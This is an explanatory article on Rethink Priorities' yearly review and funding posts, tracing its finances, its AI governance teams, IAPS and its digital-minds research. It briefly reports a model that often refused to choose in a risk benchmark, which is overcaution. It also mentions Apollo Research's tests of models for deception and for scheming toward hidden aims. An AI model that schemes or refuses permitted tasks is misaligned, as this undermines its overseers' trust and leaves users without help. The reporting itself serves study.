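# Rethink Priorities' yearly reviews, plans and funding-gap posts

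## What the posts are and how to find the right one

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a research organization that Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) and Marcus A. Davis founded in January 2018. Its staff study animal welfare, global health and development, the risks of advanced AI, and how to choose between such causes. Most of its readers belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Near the end of every year since 2018, RP has posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, about its past year's work, its plans for the next year and the money it wants. The
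 share of the posts given to each topic has changed a good deal.

The posts come out in the giving season, when many donors decide where to give. They are first-hand records and often candid, but the people who write them are also raising funds.

### The organization behind the posts

Before RP, the founders helped start a group that texted new parents in India reminders to vaccinate their children. Wildeford and Davis explained in June 2023 that they wanted to apply the evidence-heavy methods of global health to neglected areas such as animal welfare and the risks of new technology. When their first funding request failed, they launched RP anyway as a six-month experiment with $12,500 of their own money, according to a footnote in Rethink Priorities (2022), and promised to close it if they saw no discernible impact within a year. By December 2018, RP had a team of ten and a budget of $447,000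 for the year ahead (Hurford and Davis, 2018).

RP was not yet a separate legal entity. It was a project within a larger nonprofit, Rethink Charity, which acted as its fiscal sponsor by providing its legal status, payroll and administration. This arrangement suited a staff of two or three, but became less suitable as RP took up more of Rethink Charity's payroll and budget, and Rethink Priorities (2019) announced that RP would leave. Rethink Priorities (2020) reported that RP became an independent US charity in July 2020, with a board made up of Davis and four outsiders. RP has since become a fiscal sponsor itself, for groups including the AI organizations Epoch and Apollo Research.

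The founders ran RP together, as lead researchers in 2018, co-executive directors in 2020 and co-CEOs by 2022. Wildeford was still co-CEO in July 2023, but by November 2024 Rethink Priorities (2024) listed Davis as the only CEO. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025) describes 2025 as his first full year in sole charge.

### Influence at one remove

RP's researchers try to change what funders and other organizations do. RP mostly does not run programs for people or animals itself, and year after year it describes its researchers as "a step or two removed from direct work".

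The invertebrate research is an example. In 2019 RP's staff searched the scientific literature for signs of sentience in 18 groups of animals, checking each for 53 features. They later built on that review in the Moral Weight Project, which tried to compare how much welfare different species are capable of, and they helped set up new groups to work on insects and shrimp. RP can supply arguments to a grantmaker deciding how much to spend on shrimp, but it can't make the decision.

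That grantmaker has very often been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), RP's largest funder in these years. In 2022 RP worked on about 60 pieces of research, roughly a third of them commissioned, mainly by Open Philanthropy. RP reported that influencing Open Philanthropy was the most common route to impact across the organization that year. Open Philanthropy was therefore RP's main funder, client and audience, which matters when RP cites its funders' confidence as a reason to give.

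RP's description of itself has widened over time. In 2021 it called itself a research institute, a consultancy and a think tank (Rethink Priorities, 2021). A year later it added "accelerator, incubator, and base for new priority projects". By November 2023 it called itself a "research and implementation group" (Rethink Priorities, 2023), and from 2024 a "think-and-do tank".

RP's account of its founding purpose has also changed. In the 2025 edition, Davis writes that he and Wildeford saw too few organizations doing the comparative analysis that good allocation needs, and he presents comparison across causes as a particular strength of RP. In 2019, RP said almost the opposite, that it would look for new interventions within causes rather than rank causes against each other, because that was more tractable and less neglected. Both accounts may be sincere, but the post from a given year is a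 better guide to what RP was for at the time than a later summary.

### The editions

Two of the posts below marked RP's fifth anniversary and are not part of the yearly series. The founders' reflection came out in June 2023. In the fuller report that followed in July, Rethink Priorities (2023) counted over 125 published pieces of research and more than 100 further projects.

| Date | Title | Contents |
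|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Plans for 2019 | Team, research agenda, one-year budget |
| Late 2019 | 2019 Impact and Strategy | Review of 48 publications, results of a first impact survey, two-year budget |
| Late 2020 | 2020 Impact and 2021 Strategy | Review, new board and legal status, feedback from users, low and high budgets |
| November 2021 | 2021 Impact and 2022 Strategy | Review, biographies of new staff, stakeholder interviews, three budgets |
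| November 2022 | 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps | Review, strategy, three growth scenarios, long appendix of work done |
| June 2023 | Five-year reflection by the founders | Origins, launch principles revisited, mistakes, bottlenecks |
| July 2023 | Five-year report | Accomplishments, mistakes, plans, call for donations; also a PDF |
| 15 November 2023 | 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps | Executive summary, with links to a six-page PDF and the full report |
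| November 2024 | Funding Needs | Projects with prices; the yearly review is a separate document |
| 18 November 2025 | 2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs | Results, plans and money by department in a single post |

Searches in early December 2026 returned no edition for that year, but one may well exist, since RP usually posts in November and search indexes can lag by months. The latest result from RP was its 19 August 2026 entry in the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), where it advertised for a director of global health and development.

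The posts vary in length and detail. The 2018 post is a short plan covering the team, possible research topics and costs. The 2022 post is much longer, with 59 footnotes. It estimates how much money RP would need to stay the same size, to grow by about a quarter in 2023, or to more than double over two years. It also lists eight things that might force RP to pause its growth, with a subjective probability for each. Too little management capacity is given about 10% with no growth and 35% with the fastest growth. Lack of money is given 0%, on the assumption that the funds would arrive in every scenario. Seven months later, Wildeford and Davis named money as RP's biggest bottleneck.

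After that, RP began to split up the material. The November 2023 post is only the executive summary of a longer report. The 2024 post is a fundraising appeal, written for a "Marginal Funding Week" in which organizations on the Forum explained what they would do with extra donations. It includes about a page of highlights from the year, but the full review and the details of the funding gaps are in a separate 2024 report. In 2025 RP put results, plans and finances back into one post. It also published shorter versions, including a landing page on its own site and a brochure for donors, *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025).

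### Which document answers which question

The 2018 plan and the founders' June 2023 reflection are best read together for RP's origins. The plan sets out the original intentions, and the reflection shows which of them the founders dropped. For instance, they gave up the aim of going from first research to first publication in about a month, because more people had begun to rely on RP's answers and mistakes had more serious consequences.

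The appendix to the 2022 edition is the best list of Rethink Priorities' work. It is organized by team and includes projects then under way. No edition is complete. In 2023, Rethink Priorities noted that a little over half of its research was not publicly accessible, either because clients wanted it private or because nobody had time to prepare it for publication. Some of its global health reports also appear on its website months after the work ends, so it may still have done a lot of research in a year with few publications.

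Work on AI often appears under headings that don't mention AI. Until 2023, AI governance was part of a department called Longtermism, named after the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. AI governance is the study and design of laws, policies and company practices for managing the risks of advanced AI. The 2021 and 2022 breakdowns of staff time have no separate line for it, but from 2023 AI has its own share of spending. Research on digital minds, meaning computer systems that might be conscious or have interests of their own, is under Worldview Investigations, and the 2024 and 2025 editions are the places to start.

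The same two editions give the prices of particular projects, such as $20,000 for a 2025 report on whether training or deploying AI models raises the greater welfare concerns. The full 2023 report has formal accounts in its appendix, with a balance sheet and a statement of expenses, but the Forum summary does not. The two five-year posts and the stakeholder interviews in the 2021 edition are better sources for RP's own view of its failures.

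The comments are also worth reading. Under the June 2023 reflection, a reader asked where RP's money came from. One of the founders replied with a breakdown of 2022 income by type of donor, but said he had pulled the numbers himself and might have made a mistake. Under the 2025 post, RP explained why it was starting a new AI team just as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that had grown out of its old AI team, was preparing to leave RP.

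### Staff, spending and what the totals leave out

Some terms recur in every discussion of RP's finances. Unrestricted funding is money RP may spend on any of its work, but donors can instead restrict a gift to one department or project. Reserves, or runway, are money RP holds back to cover a set number of months of future spending. A funding gap is the amount RP says it still needs, including reserves, to carry out a stated plan by a stated date. Room for more funding is the further money RP believes it could use well, which may exceed what its existing work requires. RP reports staff numbers both as a headcount and as full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time workers as one.

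The table gives the totals from each year's own edition.

| Year | Staff | FTE | Spending | What the spending figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 8 | about $400,000 | No special boundary stated |
| 2020 | 16 | 13 | $833,000 | No special boundary stated |
| 2021 | 28 | 24.75 | $2.1 million | No special boundary stated |
| 2022 | 58 | 55 | $7.5 million | Includes special projects |
| 2023 | 72 | about 70 | $11.4 million | Excludes special projects' own spending |
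| 2024 | 61 | 57 | $10.3 million | Excludes sponsored projects, includes the incubated AI project |
| 2025 | – | – | $5.75 million | Six areas only; several teams left out |

RP writes its posts before the year is over, so most of these totals are forecasts and can be noticeably off. In 2020, RP expected to have spent $833,000 by the end of December, but two years later, in a short history of the organization, it put its 2020 spending at about $750,000 a year.

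Changes in what the totals include matter more. "Special projects" are mainly outside groups that RP fiscally sponsors. Their spending is included in the 2022 total of $7.5 million but not in the 2023 total of $11.4 million, so the two aren't directly comparable. By Rethink Priorities' count, the 11 outside organizations and initiatives it supported in 2023 spent $5.1 million. Adding that gives about $16.5 million, which would mean that the money passing through RP more than doubled in a year instead of growing by half. RP did not state the special projects' share of the 2022 total, so they can't be subtracted from that year instead.

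In a footnote to its breakdown by area for 2024, Rethink Priorities explains that it leaves out the projects it supports administratively but counts "the AI project we incubated", which is IAPS. AI accounted for 38% of that year's resources, or roughly $3.9 million.

The apparent drop from $10.3 million in 2024 to $5.75 million in 2025 is probably mostly due to differences in what the figures include. The 2025 figure is the sum of a table covering five research areas plus core operations. A footnote says the table excludes Rethink Priorities' development (fundraising) team, its Special Projects team and a new cross-cutting research team. IAPS also seems to be missing. The footnote that explicitly excludes it applies to the 2026 budget, not this table, but the table's only AI line is $25,000 for the new AI Strategy team, far too little to cover a think tank. Without the AI share, the 2024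 figure is about $6.4 million, which is not far above $5.75 million, and the 2025 figure still leaves out the other missing teams.

The 2026 budget also suggests that the $5.75 million in the 2025 table is a partial figure, not RP's total for the year. RP budgets $7.5 million for 2026 "assuming no growth", excluding IAPS and the self-financing special projects. That is 30% more than the 2025 figure, and RP does not reconcile the two. A no-growth budget could hardly exceed current spending by that much unless the 2025 table omits a good deal. The drop in headcount from 72 to 61 during 2024 is firmer evidence that RP had shrunk.

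## Tracing the AI governance work from year to year

RP's AI governance work has changed name and department several times. AI was an item on a list in 2018, had its own team by 2022, and had its own think tank by the end of 2023.

### Before there was a team

The December 2018 plan listed AI among the catastrophic risks that RP might look into. In 2019, RP thought that lessons from research on nuclear arms control might apply to AI. RP resumed longtermist work on a small scale in 2020, but the work it reported in 2021 was still about nuclear weapons and the accuracy of forecasts.

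The AI team began by working for a funder, Open Philanthropy. In November 2021 Rethink Priorities reported that it had started hiring people to study the governance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) to inform Open Philanthropy's strategy. The plan for 2022 was more direct, with researchers and fellows taking on projects "on behalf of Open Philanthropy". A year later Rethink Priorities described the team's priorities as a mix of Open Philanthropy's, those of other stakeholders and its own. The team may have gained some independence, or Rethink Priorities may just have worded the plan more carefully.

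### Two teams in 2022

The Longtermism department grew from three people to 19 during 2022, counting fellows, contractors and assistants. Twelve of them were on the AI Governance and Strategy team and seven were on the General Longtermism team.

The AI team's best-documented achievement that year was the Long-Term AI Strategy Retreat, which it ran in September 2022 for about 35 researchers and practitioners. The team surveyed participants beforehand and collected their views on some 30 strategic questions in an exit survey. On average, attendees rated the retreat as many times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. People tend to give generous ratings at the end of a good retreat, but Rethink Priorities also reported that some attendees had formed discussion groups and that its own staff were following up on questions raised there.

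RP listed only four published pieces from the team: an essay on how to avoid a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, a reading list on competition law, advice on writing executive summaries and a list of career resources. Most of the research was unfinished or confidential, so the list of ongoing projects gives a better idea of what the 12 people were doing.

One project was a survey of experts on "intermediate goals" for AI governance, meaning changes that would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. RP developed it with Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and thought the results could influence that funder's grants. Another was a database of policies the US government could adopt in the near or medium term, recording each policy's expected effects, how far longtermists agreed on it and how to carry it out. A third project looked for ways to monitor and restrict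 who holds and uses AI chips. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips, so a government that can track them has some idea of who could build such a model.

Staff were also studying possible safety agreements between the US and China, how fast AI technologies spread, and bounties for people who find safety problems in AI systems. They were writing a report that would give companies and policymakers a "toolkit" of 15 to 20 measures against catastrophic AI incidents.

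Several of these projects led to publications. RP published a series on the spread of large language models in December 2022 and the results of the survey in March 2023. Reports on international safety agreements and on safety bounties followed later in 2023. The interest in chips has lasted longest. In November 2026, the home page of the think tank IAPS, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, still listed two closely related subjects among its focus areas: technical ways of enforcing US export controls, and "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are features built into chips to help enforce rules about their use.

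### The end of the FTX Future Fund

Rethink Priorities set up its General Longtermism team largely to work with the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had a great deal of money to give away, and the team was meant to help by preparing longtermist "megaprojects", which might reduce existential risk while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. (Existential risks are those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) The team ranked ideas for these projects and modeled their cost-effectiveness. It also worked on refuges for use in a global catastrophe, looked into biosecurity projects, and ran a ten-day camp for 13 Brazilian students.

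FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month of that year's post, and the fund closed. RP had enough reserves not to feel threatened as an organization, but said some of its most promising new projects would have to wait for new funders. It also reconsidered the team's purpose. The best projects it had found needed only millions of dollars, so RP thought it might continue them for someone else.

In 2023 the team became the Existential Security team. Its new task was to find and develop promising ideas for projects to reduce existential risk, and to recruit founders to run them. By July it was concentrating on AI safety. The examples Rethink Priorities gave were better security at AI companies, help for researchers who wanted to move from building AI to making it safe, and efforts to bring more people into AI policy.

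Losing the FTX Future Fund may have pushed the team toward AI, though RP never says so explicitly. The timing fits, and the Fund had been a client interested in many kinds of catastrophe, but public and political interest in AI also rose sharply in 2023. The effect on staffing is clearer. In November 2022, RP said that a lack of money had not notably limited the Longtermism department that year. Eight months later, the Existential Security team had managers with spare time but could not afford to hire staff for them to manage.

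### From a team to a think tank

The AI Governance and Strategy team narrowed its work in 2023. By July Rethink Priorities described four workstreams:

- **Compute governance**, which uses control over chips and computing power to manage AI.
- **China**, and its place in AI governance.
- **Lab governance**, meaning how the companies that build advanced AI manage its risks.
- **US regulation**, including which rules for the most advanced systems would help and which would backfire.

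The kind of work changed too. The 2022 list includes some slow, broad projects, such as one on what the years before transformative AI would look like. In 2023 the team turned to quick projects for governments and AI companies that had decisions to make soon, and RP said that demand for this work exceeded what its staff could supply. It wanted to hire people to work on questions such as how to improve the 2022 US controls on semiconductor exports.

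Later that year the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, its mission was to reduce the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI (the most capable systems) by doing research and strengthening coordination and training in the field. The November 2023 edition presents the launch as one of the year's main developments but doesn't mention that Rethink Priorities' own AI team would soon disappear from its staff list.

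On 12 March 2024, a commenter, MHR, asked under the November 2023 post why Rethink Priorities (RP) no longer listed any staff under AI governance or existential security. MHR also asked whether sponsored projects would now do all of this work, and whether RP passed unrestricted donations on to them.

Wildeford replied on 3 May that RP's work on AI and existential risk continued, internally in the Worldview Investigations team (which studies digital minds, among other things) and externally through sponsored projects. Former members of both missing teams were working "under a new banner", which he did not name. More than 50 people in the sponsored projects worked on AI, and he spent nearly all his time on it. But RP did not pass unrestricted money to those projects, so donors who wanted to support them had to say so.

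The reply settles the main worry, since the work had continued after the people moved. It also had a consequence for donors that the November post had not spelled out. An unrestricted gift to RP in 2024 might have paid for philosophical research on AI, but by Wildeford's account it would not have reached the sponsored projects that did most of the other AI work. When Davis became sole CEO, Rethink Priorities announced that Wildeford would stay on to work on AI projects and remain chief advisory executive of IAPS.

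### Projects that RP houses but does not direct

In 2022, RP became the fiscal sponsor of Epoch, which forecasts the development of advanced AI. RP supported Epoch's first round of hiring, and RP's AI team gave it advice. In 2023, RP also began sponsoring Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

RP lends such groups its legal status and runs their administration, while they raise their own money and pay RP a fee. Owain Evans, who directs another sponsored project, Truthful AI, told RP that the arrangement let his group hire quickly and let him keep his visa.

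In the 2025 edition, Davis and colleagues list work by Apollo, which RP sponsors, including its work with OpenAI on training models not to scheme and its tests of two OpenAI models before their release. RP's administrators helped make these results possible, but Apollo did the research and deserves credit for the findings. RP's own count of 180 research outputs for 2025 excludes sponsored projects.

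IAPS doesn't fit neatly into either category. It grew out of RP's own staff, and the count of 180 includes its work, but as late as April 2026 IAPS described itself on its website as fiscally sponsored by RP and accountable to RP's board.

The list of sponsored projects also changes. Rethink Priorities named Epoch among the projects it supported in 2024, but not among those it described a year later. By then the AI projects included Truthful AI; the Centre for AI Security and Access, which works on sharing AI's benefits safely around the world; and the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which runs courses on AI and the law.

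### One team leaves and another starts

In November 2025 Davis and colleagues wrote that IAPS would become a fully separate organization in 2026, and announced an AI Strategy team to launch that year with two to four researchers. The team would look for gaps in the work on AI risk, advise funders and policymakers on them, and help new projects start. Possible examples were institutions to hold AI companies accountable and ways for the companies to share safety information among themselves.

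MHR returned two days later to ask why RP would start another AI governance team when it had just let one go. Davis answered the same day that both organizations thought they could achieve more apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. IAPS concentrated on policy in Washington, and he thought that plenty of other AI work remained and that RP might be better placed to start new groups and explore new areas of research.

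The answer makes sense, though it gives little detail about the split. It also suggests that MHR's comparison was slightly off. The plan to find gaps and launch projects to fill them is much closer to the Existential Security team's work in 2023 than to the policy research that became IAPS. The advice to funders goes back further, to the reason RP gave for hiring an AI team in 2021. RP seems to be rebuilding the parts of its old AI work that IAPS did not take with it.

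Progress since then is hard to see from outside. On 20 November 2025 Kieran Greig, who co-wrote the post, invited people to express interest in analyst jobs on the new team (kierangreig, 2025, *kierangreig's Quick takes*). When another reader asked how the team related to IAPS, he pointed to Davis's answer. On 28 January 2026 he advertised for someone to lead the team. The job description, Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*, set a deadline of 8 February and made the new leader responsible for establishing the team and setting its direction. So the team still had no permanent leader at the end of January, and RP does not seem to have announced who got the job.

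IAPS was still active in November 2026, when its home page featured a plan for dealing with foreign access to advanced American chips through cloud services and a strategy for directing enough automated research toward safety and security. It was also preparing to run its own finances. In an undated advertisement for a finance manager, IAPS promised help from its sponsor's finance staff "as they help us spin out". Neither organization appears to have announced that the separation is complete.

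### Has the AI work grown or shrunk?

RP publishes a breakdown of its work by cause in most editions, but the categories change too much for the shares to show how its interest in AI developed.

| Year | RP's category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Longtermism | 8% | Work from before the AI team existed |
| 2021 | Longtermism | 23% | Nuclear risk, forecasting, start of AI hiring |
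| 2022 | Longtermism | 36% | AI team and General Longtermism team |
| 2023 | AI | 23% | AI governance work, including the team that became IAPS |
| 2023 | Existential security | 10% | The former General Longtermism team |
| 2024 | Advanced AI | 38% | Includes IAPS, excludes sponsored projects |
| 2025 | AI Strategy | 0.4% ($25,000 of $5.75 million) | The new team only |

Rethink Priorities' 2021 staff-time figures add up to 109%: 61% for animal welfare, 23% for longtermism, 9% for global health, 8% for research on the EA movement and 8% for other projects. Some projects may have counted toward two causes, or one of the numbers may be wrong. If every figure is too high by the same proportion, longtermism's share was about 21%.

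RP measured staff time in 2021 and 2022 and spending in 2023, but it says the two were close in both 2022 and 2023. The changes in category affect the comparison more. The 2022 figure of 36% covers both longtermist teams, while the 2023 figure of 23% covers AI governance alone. Twelve of the longtermist department's 19 people worked on AI governance. If time followed headcount, AI governance took up about 23% of RP's time in 2022, the same as its share of spending in 2023.

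AI work also grew less in 2024 than the rise from 23% to 38% of spending suggests. The existential security team had already turned to AI safety by mid-2023, and the 2024 breakdown has no line for existential security. If the 2024 figure includes what was left of that team's work, the comparable 2023 figure is 33%. RP's total spending fell from $11.4 million in 2023 to $10.3 million in 2024, so on that basis spending on AI work rose from about $3.8 million to $3.9 million while spending on everything else fell.

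The AI spending figure of $25,000 for 2025, in the last row of the table, is more than 99% lower than the $3.9 million for 2024, but the two are not comparable. The 2025 figure covers only a team that RP did not plan to launch until 2026, and the 2025 table appears to leave out IAPS.

That omission could matter a lot, judging by IAPS's grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS's salaries and running costs in January 2024, and another $828,049 in April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The total, about $3.7 million, is close to all of RP's AI spending for the year. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the grants could cover more than 12 months. Still, most of the money in the 2024 AI figure was probably for IAPS, and taking IAPS out of the table would remove nearly all of it even if no one lost a job.

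The 2025 table also omits sponsored projects, which RP expected to spend about $7.7 million that year, more than everything in the table combined. At least four of the seven projects that Davis and colleagues describe work mainly on AI, but RP does not break down the spending by project.

The 2025 table supports the narrower conclusion that RP was paying for very little AI governance work of its own outside IAPS. Whether the work as a whole grew or shrank that year also depends on IAPS's 2025 spending, which RP's post does not include.

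## Following the research on digital minds and public opinion of AI

RP's AI governance staff left for IAPS and other projects, but two of its remaining teams kept working on AI. Worldview Investigations, the team that studies how to compare causes, examined whether AI systems could matter morally. Surveys and Data Analysis asked people what they thought of AI and how they used it. For 2025, RP expected to spend $825,000 on Worldview Investigations and $355,000 on surveys. Both sums include work unrelated to AI, and the posts don't give AI's share.

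### The 2024 proposals and what became of them

The November 2024 post proposed three pieces of work on digital minds: a model for estimating whether AI systems are conscious, a short review of the possible scale of "digital welfare" by 2040, and the $20,000 report on welfare concerns in training and deploying AI models.

The consciousness model was the planned project most likely to be completed. In a research agenda posted the same month, Rethink Priorities (2024) said it was already working on the model, and according to a footnote in the funding post, one donor funded it. Davis and colleagues later promised to publish the model in early 2026 and to hold a launch event with New York University. Both happened on 23 January 2026, the date announced in Rethink Priorities' *digital consciousness model launch events*.

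The review of scale came out in December 2025, but it covered the years to 2050 and counted minds rather than measuring welfare. The training and deployment report does not appear among the results or plans in the 2025 edition. RP had offered to write it if someone paid for it, so perhaps it found no funder.

### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Theories of consciousness disagree about what produces subjective experience. Living neurons are strong evidence of it under some views and hardly matter under others. The model applies each view to the same facts, then combines the results.

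1. The researchers chose 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which looks for a central store of information that the system's specialized parts can all use. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.
2. They described each stance by the general features it treats as evidence, and how strongly. There are 20 features in all, including attention, self-modeling and biological similarity.
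3. They linked the features to 206 indicators that are easier to check, such as whether the system is carbon-based or how well it solves a set of visual puzzles.
4. They asked experts how likely the system was to have each indicator.
5. From those probabilities they drew hundreds of random sets of yes-or-no answers. For each set and each stance, the model updates the probability of the features, and through them the probability of consciousness.
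6. They pooled the results, giving more weight to stances that a separate group of 13 experts found more plausible.

The updating uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by a likelihood ratio to get the odds after. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is conscious than if it isn't. Two settings determine the ratio for each feature. "Support" is how many times more common the feature is in conscious systems than in others, and "demandingness" is how rare it is in non-conscious systems.

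If a feature has strong support and is strongly demanding, finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7, and finding it absent multiplies them by 0.3. If a feature has strong support but is strongly undemanding, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, because most systems have it anyway, and finding it absent multiplies them by 0.14.

Every system starts with a one-in-six probability of consciousness. That is plainly too low for humans, but using the same figure for every system isolates the effect of the indicators.

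### What the model found

The researchers applied the model to large language models from 2024, humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | Combined probability | Range across stances | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 60% to 96% | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 49% | 20% to 82% | 4.6 |
| 2024 LLMs | 8% | 2% to 57% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.6% | up to 3% | 0.05 |

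The evidence therefore counts against consciousness in the 2024 models, but not decisively. It lowers the odds from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 12, while for ELIZA it lowers them at least twentyfold.

Results differ sharply between stances. Four of the 13 raised the probability for LLMs, and the highest result was 57%, under the stance that looks for cognitive complexity. Under the stance based on similarity to living things, the result was 2%. The pattern is roughly reversed for chickens, which do best on biology and control of a body. Anyone who already strongly favors one family of theories therefore learns more from that family's row than from the combined figure.

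Shiller and colleagues warn readers not to take the 8% as the chance that LLMs are conscious, mainly because the result depends heavily on the starting probability. Starting humans at one in two instead of one in six raises the result for humans from 85% to 95%. The researchers place more trust in the comparison of the four systems, whose ranking stayed the same under every starting probability they tried.

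Another reason not to quote the 8% is that the paper describes it as an average of the stances' judgments, but it seems to be the median of all the pooled runs. A plain average of the 13 stances' medians would be at least 9%, because one is 57%, three others are above one in six and none is below 2%. By that measure, the evidence against LLM consciousness would look somewhat weaker.

The data are also thin. Sixteen experts answered questions about LLMs, but only six answered all of them. Two experts answered questions about chickens, and the researchers filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves. Some indicators require judgment, such as whether an LLM really "prefers" anything, and an expert's general view of machine minds could influence the answer. The model also treats related indicators as independent evidence, which risks counting the same thing twice, and its 13 stances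 leave out several known theories and any not yet developed.

The model also can't be checked against known cases, as a weather forecast can. The paper offers its sensible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA as reassurance. But in the comments under arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026), *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*, Derek Shiller wrote that the team would probably have reconsidered the one-in-six starting point if those results had all been "really implausible". That is reasonable practice, but it makes the plausible results a weaker test of the model.

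Shiller also explained that the team was aiming for something close to a consensus, and he had not pushed for more weight on his own favorite theory. The combined result is best read as a summary of a divided field. Results from a rival model, in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), also appear to depend heavily on the assessor. A reading of the evidence favorable to current LLMs gives a probability of about 40% when five levels of description count equally, but about 10% when most of the weight goes to the finest-grained levels, as theorists who stress living bodies would prefer.

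The 2024 AI models were already old when the paper came out, so the published results should not be taken as conclusions about the systems people use now. RP planned to extend the work to newer systems in 2026. According to a note added to the paper, *The Economist* used the paper's model in August 2026 with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version.

### Counting digital minds to 2050

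If AI systems might matter morally, it is important to know how many there are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) counts the systems that look like candidates for moral concern, without trying to settle which are conscious. It identifies them by five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system must have several of these traits to be counted, but not all.

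He then estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. First, he goes through possible uses, such as virtual friends, therapists, robot pets and replacements for office workers, and guesses how quickly people will adopt each. Second, he projects the total computing power of AI chips and estimates how many minds a small share of it could run. The moderate scenario assumes digital minds get 0.01% of that power, while the optimistic one assumes 0.1% and faster growth.

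The report's summary says there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller is more cautious in the abstract, writing that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050. The uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and the optimistic chip scenario reaches 284 billion in 2050.

The report is more useful on what would drive the numbers. Shiller expects demand to be the main limit on how many digital minds exist, since there will probably be enough computing power for most of the obvious uses. In the median case, most digital minds are personable consumer products, so their number depends heavily on whether people want machines that act like people. The average across all scenarios is higher than the median because a few unlikely futures contain huge numbers of simulated characters or AI workers.

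RP calls this the first report to estimate the number systematically. But Shiller cites earlier estimates derived from basic computing operations, as well as a survey that asked experts about the total welfare of digital minds. The breakdown by use seems to be the new part, but it relies on guesses about products that mostly don't exist yet.

### The AI Cognition Initiative and attitudes to risk

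The 2025 edition grouped this research under a new name, the AI Cognition Initiative, and presented the initiative as new for 2026, though *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field, counts it as a 2025 launch. The initiative would continue the work on consciousness and also study AI systems' attitudes to risk. The team had already worked on this subject. According to Rethink Priorities' *Synthetic Cognitive Systems Initiative*, it had written three papers, under a grant from OpenAI, on how an AI system's preferences should relate to those of its users.

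A risk attitude is a tendency to seek or avoid gambles, independent of their average payoff. For example, a coin toss that pays either 20 tokens or nothing pays 10 on average. A risk-neutral person values it the same as a guaranteed 10 tokens. A risk-averse person would accept less than 10 to avoid the gamble, and a risk-seeking person would want more than 10 to give it up. A gamble's "certainty equivalent" is the guaranteed amount that a person values exactly as much as the gamble.

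Risk attitudes matter for safety because an AI agent can share its user's goals and still be reckless in pursuing them. On its website, the AI Cognition Initiative sets out three tasks: to measure these attitudes, to find ways to instill the desired ones so that they withstand attempts to break them, and to test whether groups of AI agents make cautious members reckless.

The first of these produced a paper in November 2026. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered AI models a choice between a gamble and a certain payment, changing the payment to find where each model switched. They also varied the setting, including who would benefit, whether the payoff was money or computer chips, and whether the choice was an abstract bet or a realistic story.

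Newer models turned out to be steadier and closer to risk-neutral. In the coin-toss example above, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the paper treats as perfect neutrality. (The gap between 9.49 and 10 is probably an effect of the method. The payments were whole numbers, so a model that gambles at nine and takes the certain payment at ten appears to switch at about nine and a half.)

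The researchers think newer models are steadier because they more often just calculate the average payoff. That makes them predictable, but it isn't obviously good, because a strictly risk-neutral agent would accept a small chance of disaster whenever the average payoff was good enough. The choices of many recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also depended surprisingly little on the stakes or on legal and moral constraints.

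Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. In the paper's data, Opus 5's answers varied the most of the leading models tested, although one sentence describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others. Presenting the choices together instead of one at a time changed its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens but did not change those of the other three models.

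The benchmark used only even odds, though rare disasters are the more worrying case for safety. According to its write-up, answers about lotteries also may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. Outside work gives some support to the idea that these risk attitudes are real. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on navigation, medical triage and financial tasks. Most of the models were consistent within a task and kept their rank order from one task to another, and they differed from each other less than the people did.

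A year after the announcement, RP had published work on measurement. The benchmark paper doesn't test ways of changing a model's risk attitude or the effect of reckless companions.

### What the surveys cover

RP runs two regular surveys, of which only Pulse measures public opinion. RP uses Pulse to ask the US public what they know and think about effective altruism, charitable giving and particular causes. Its second wave was in 2025. The EA Survey covers the backgrounds of people in the effective altruism movement, how they got involved and which causes they favor. Its respondents choose to take it because they are already involved, so it can't be used to measure public opinion. It used to run in most years, but recent rounds were in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

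RP has also run separate polls on AI. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jamie Elsey and David Moss polled 2,444 US adults online and adjusted the answers to match the population. Their report, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), estimated that:

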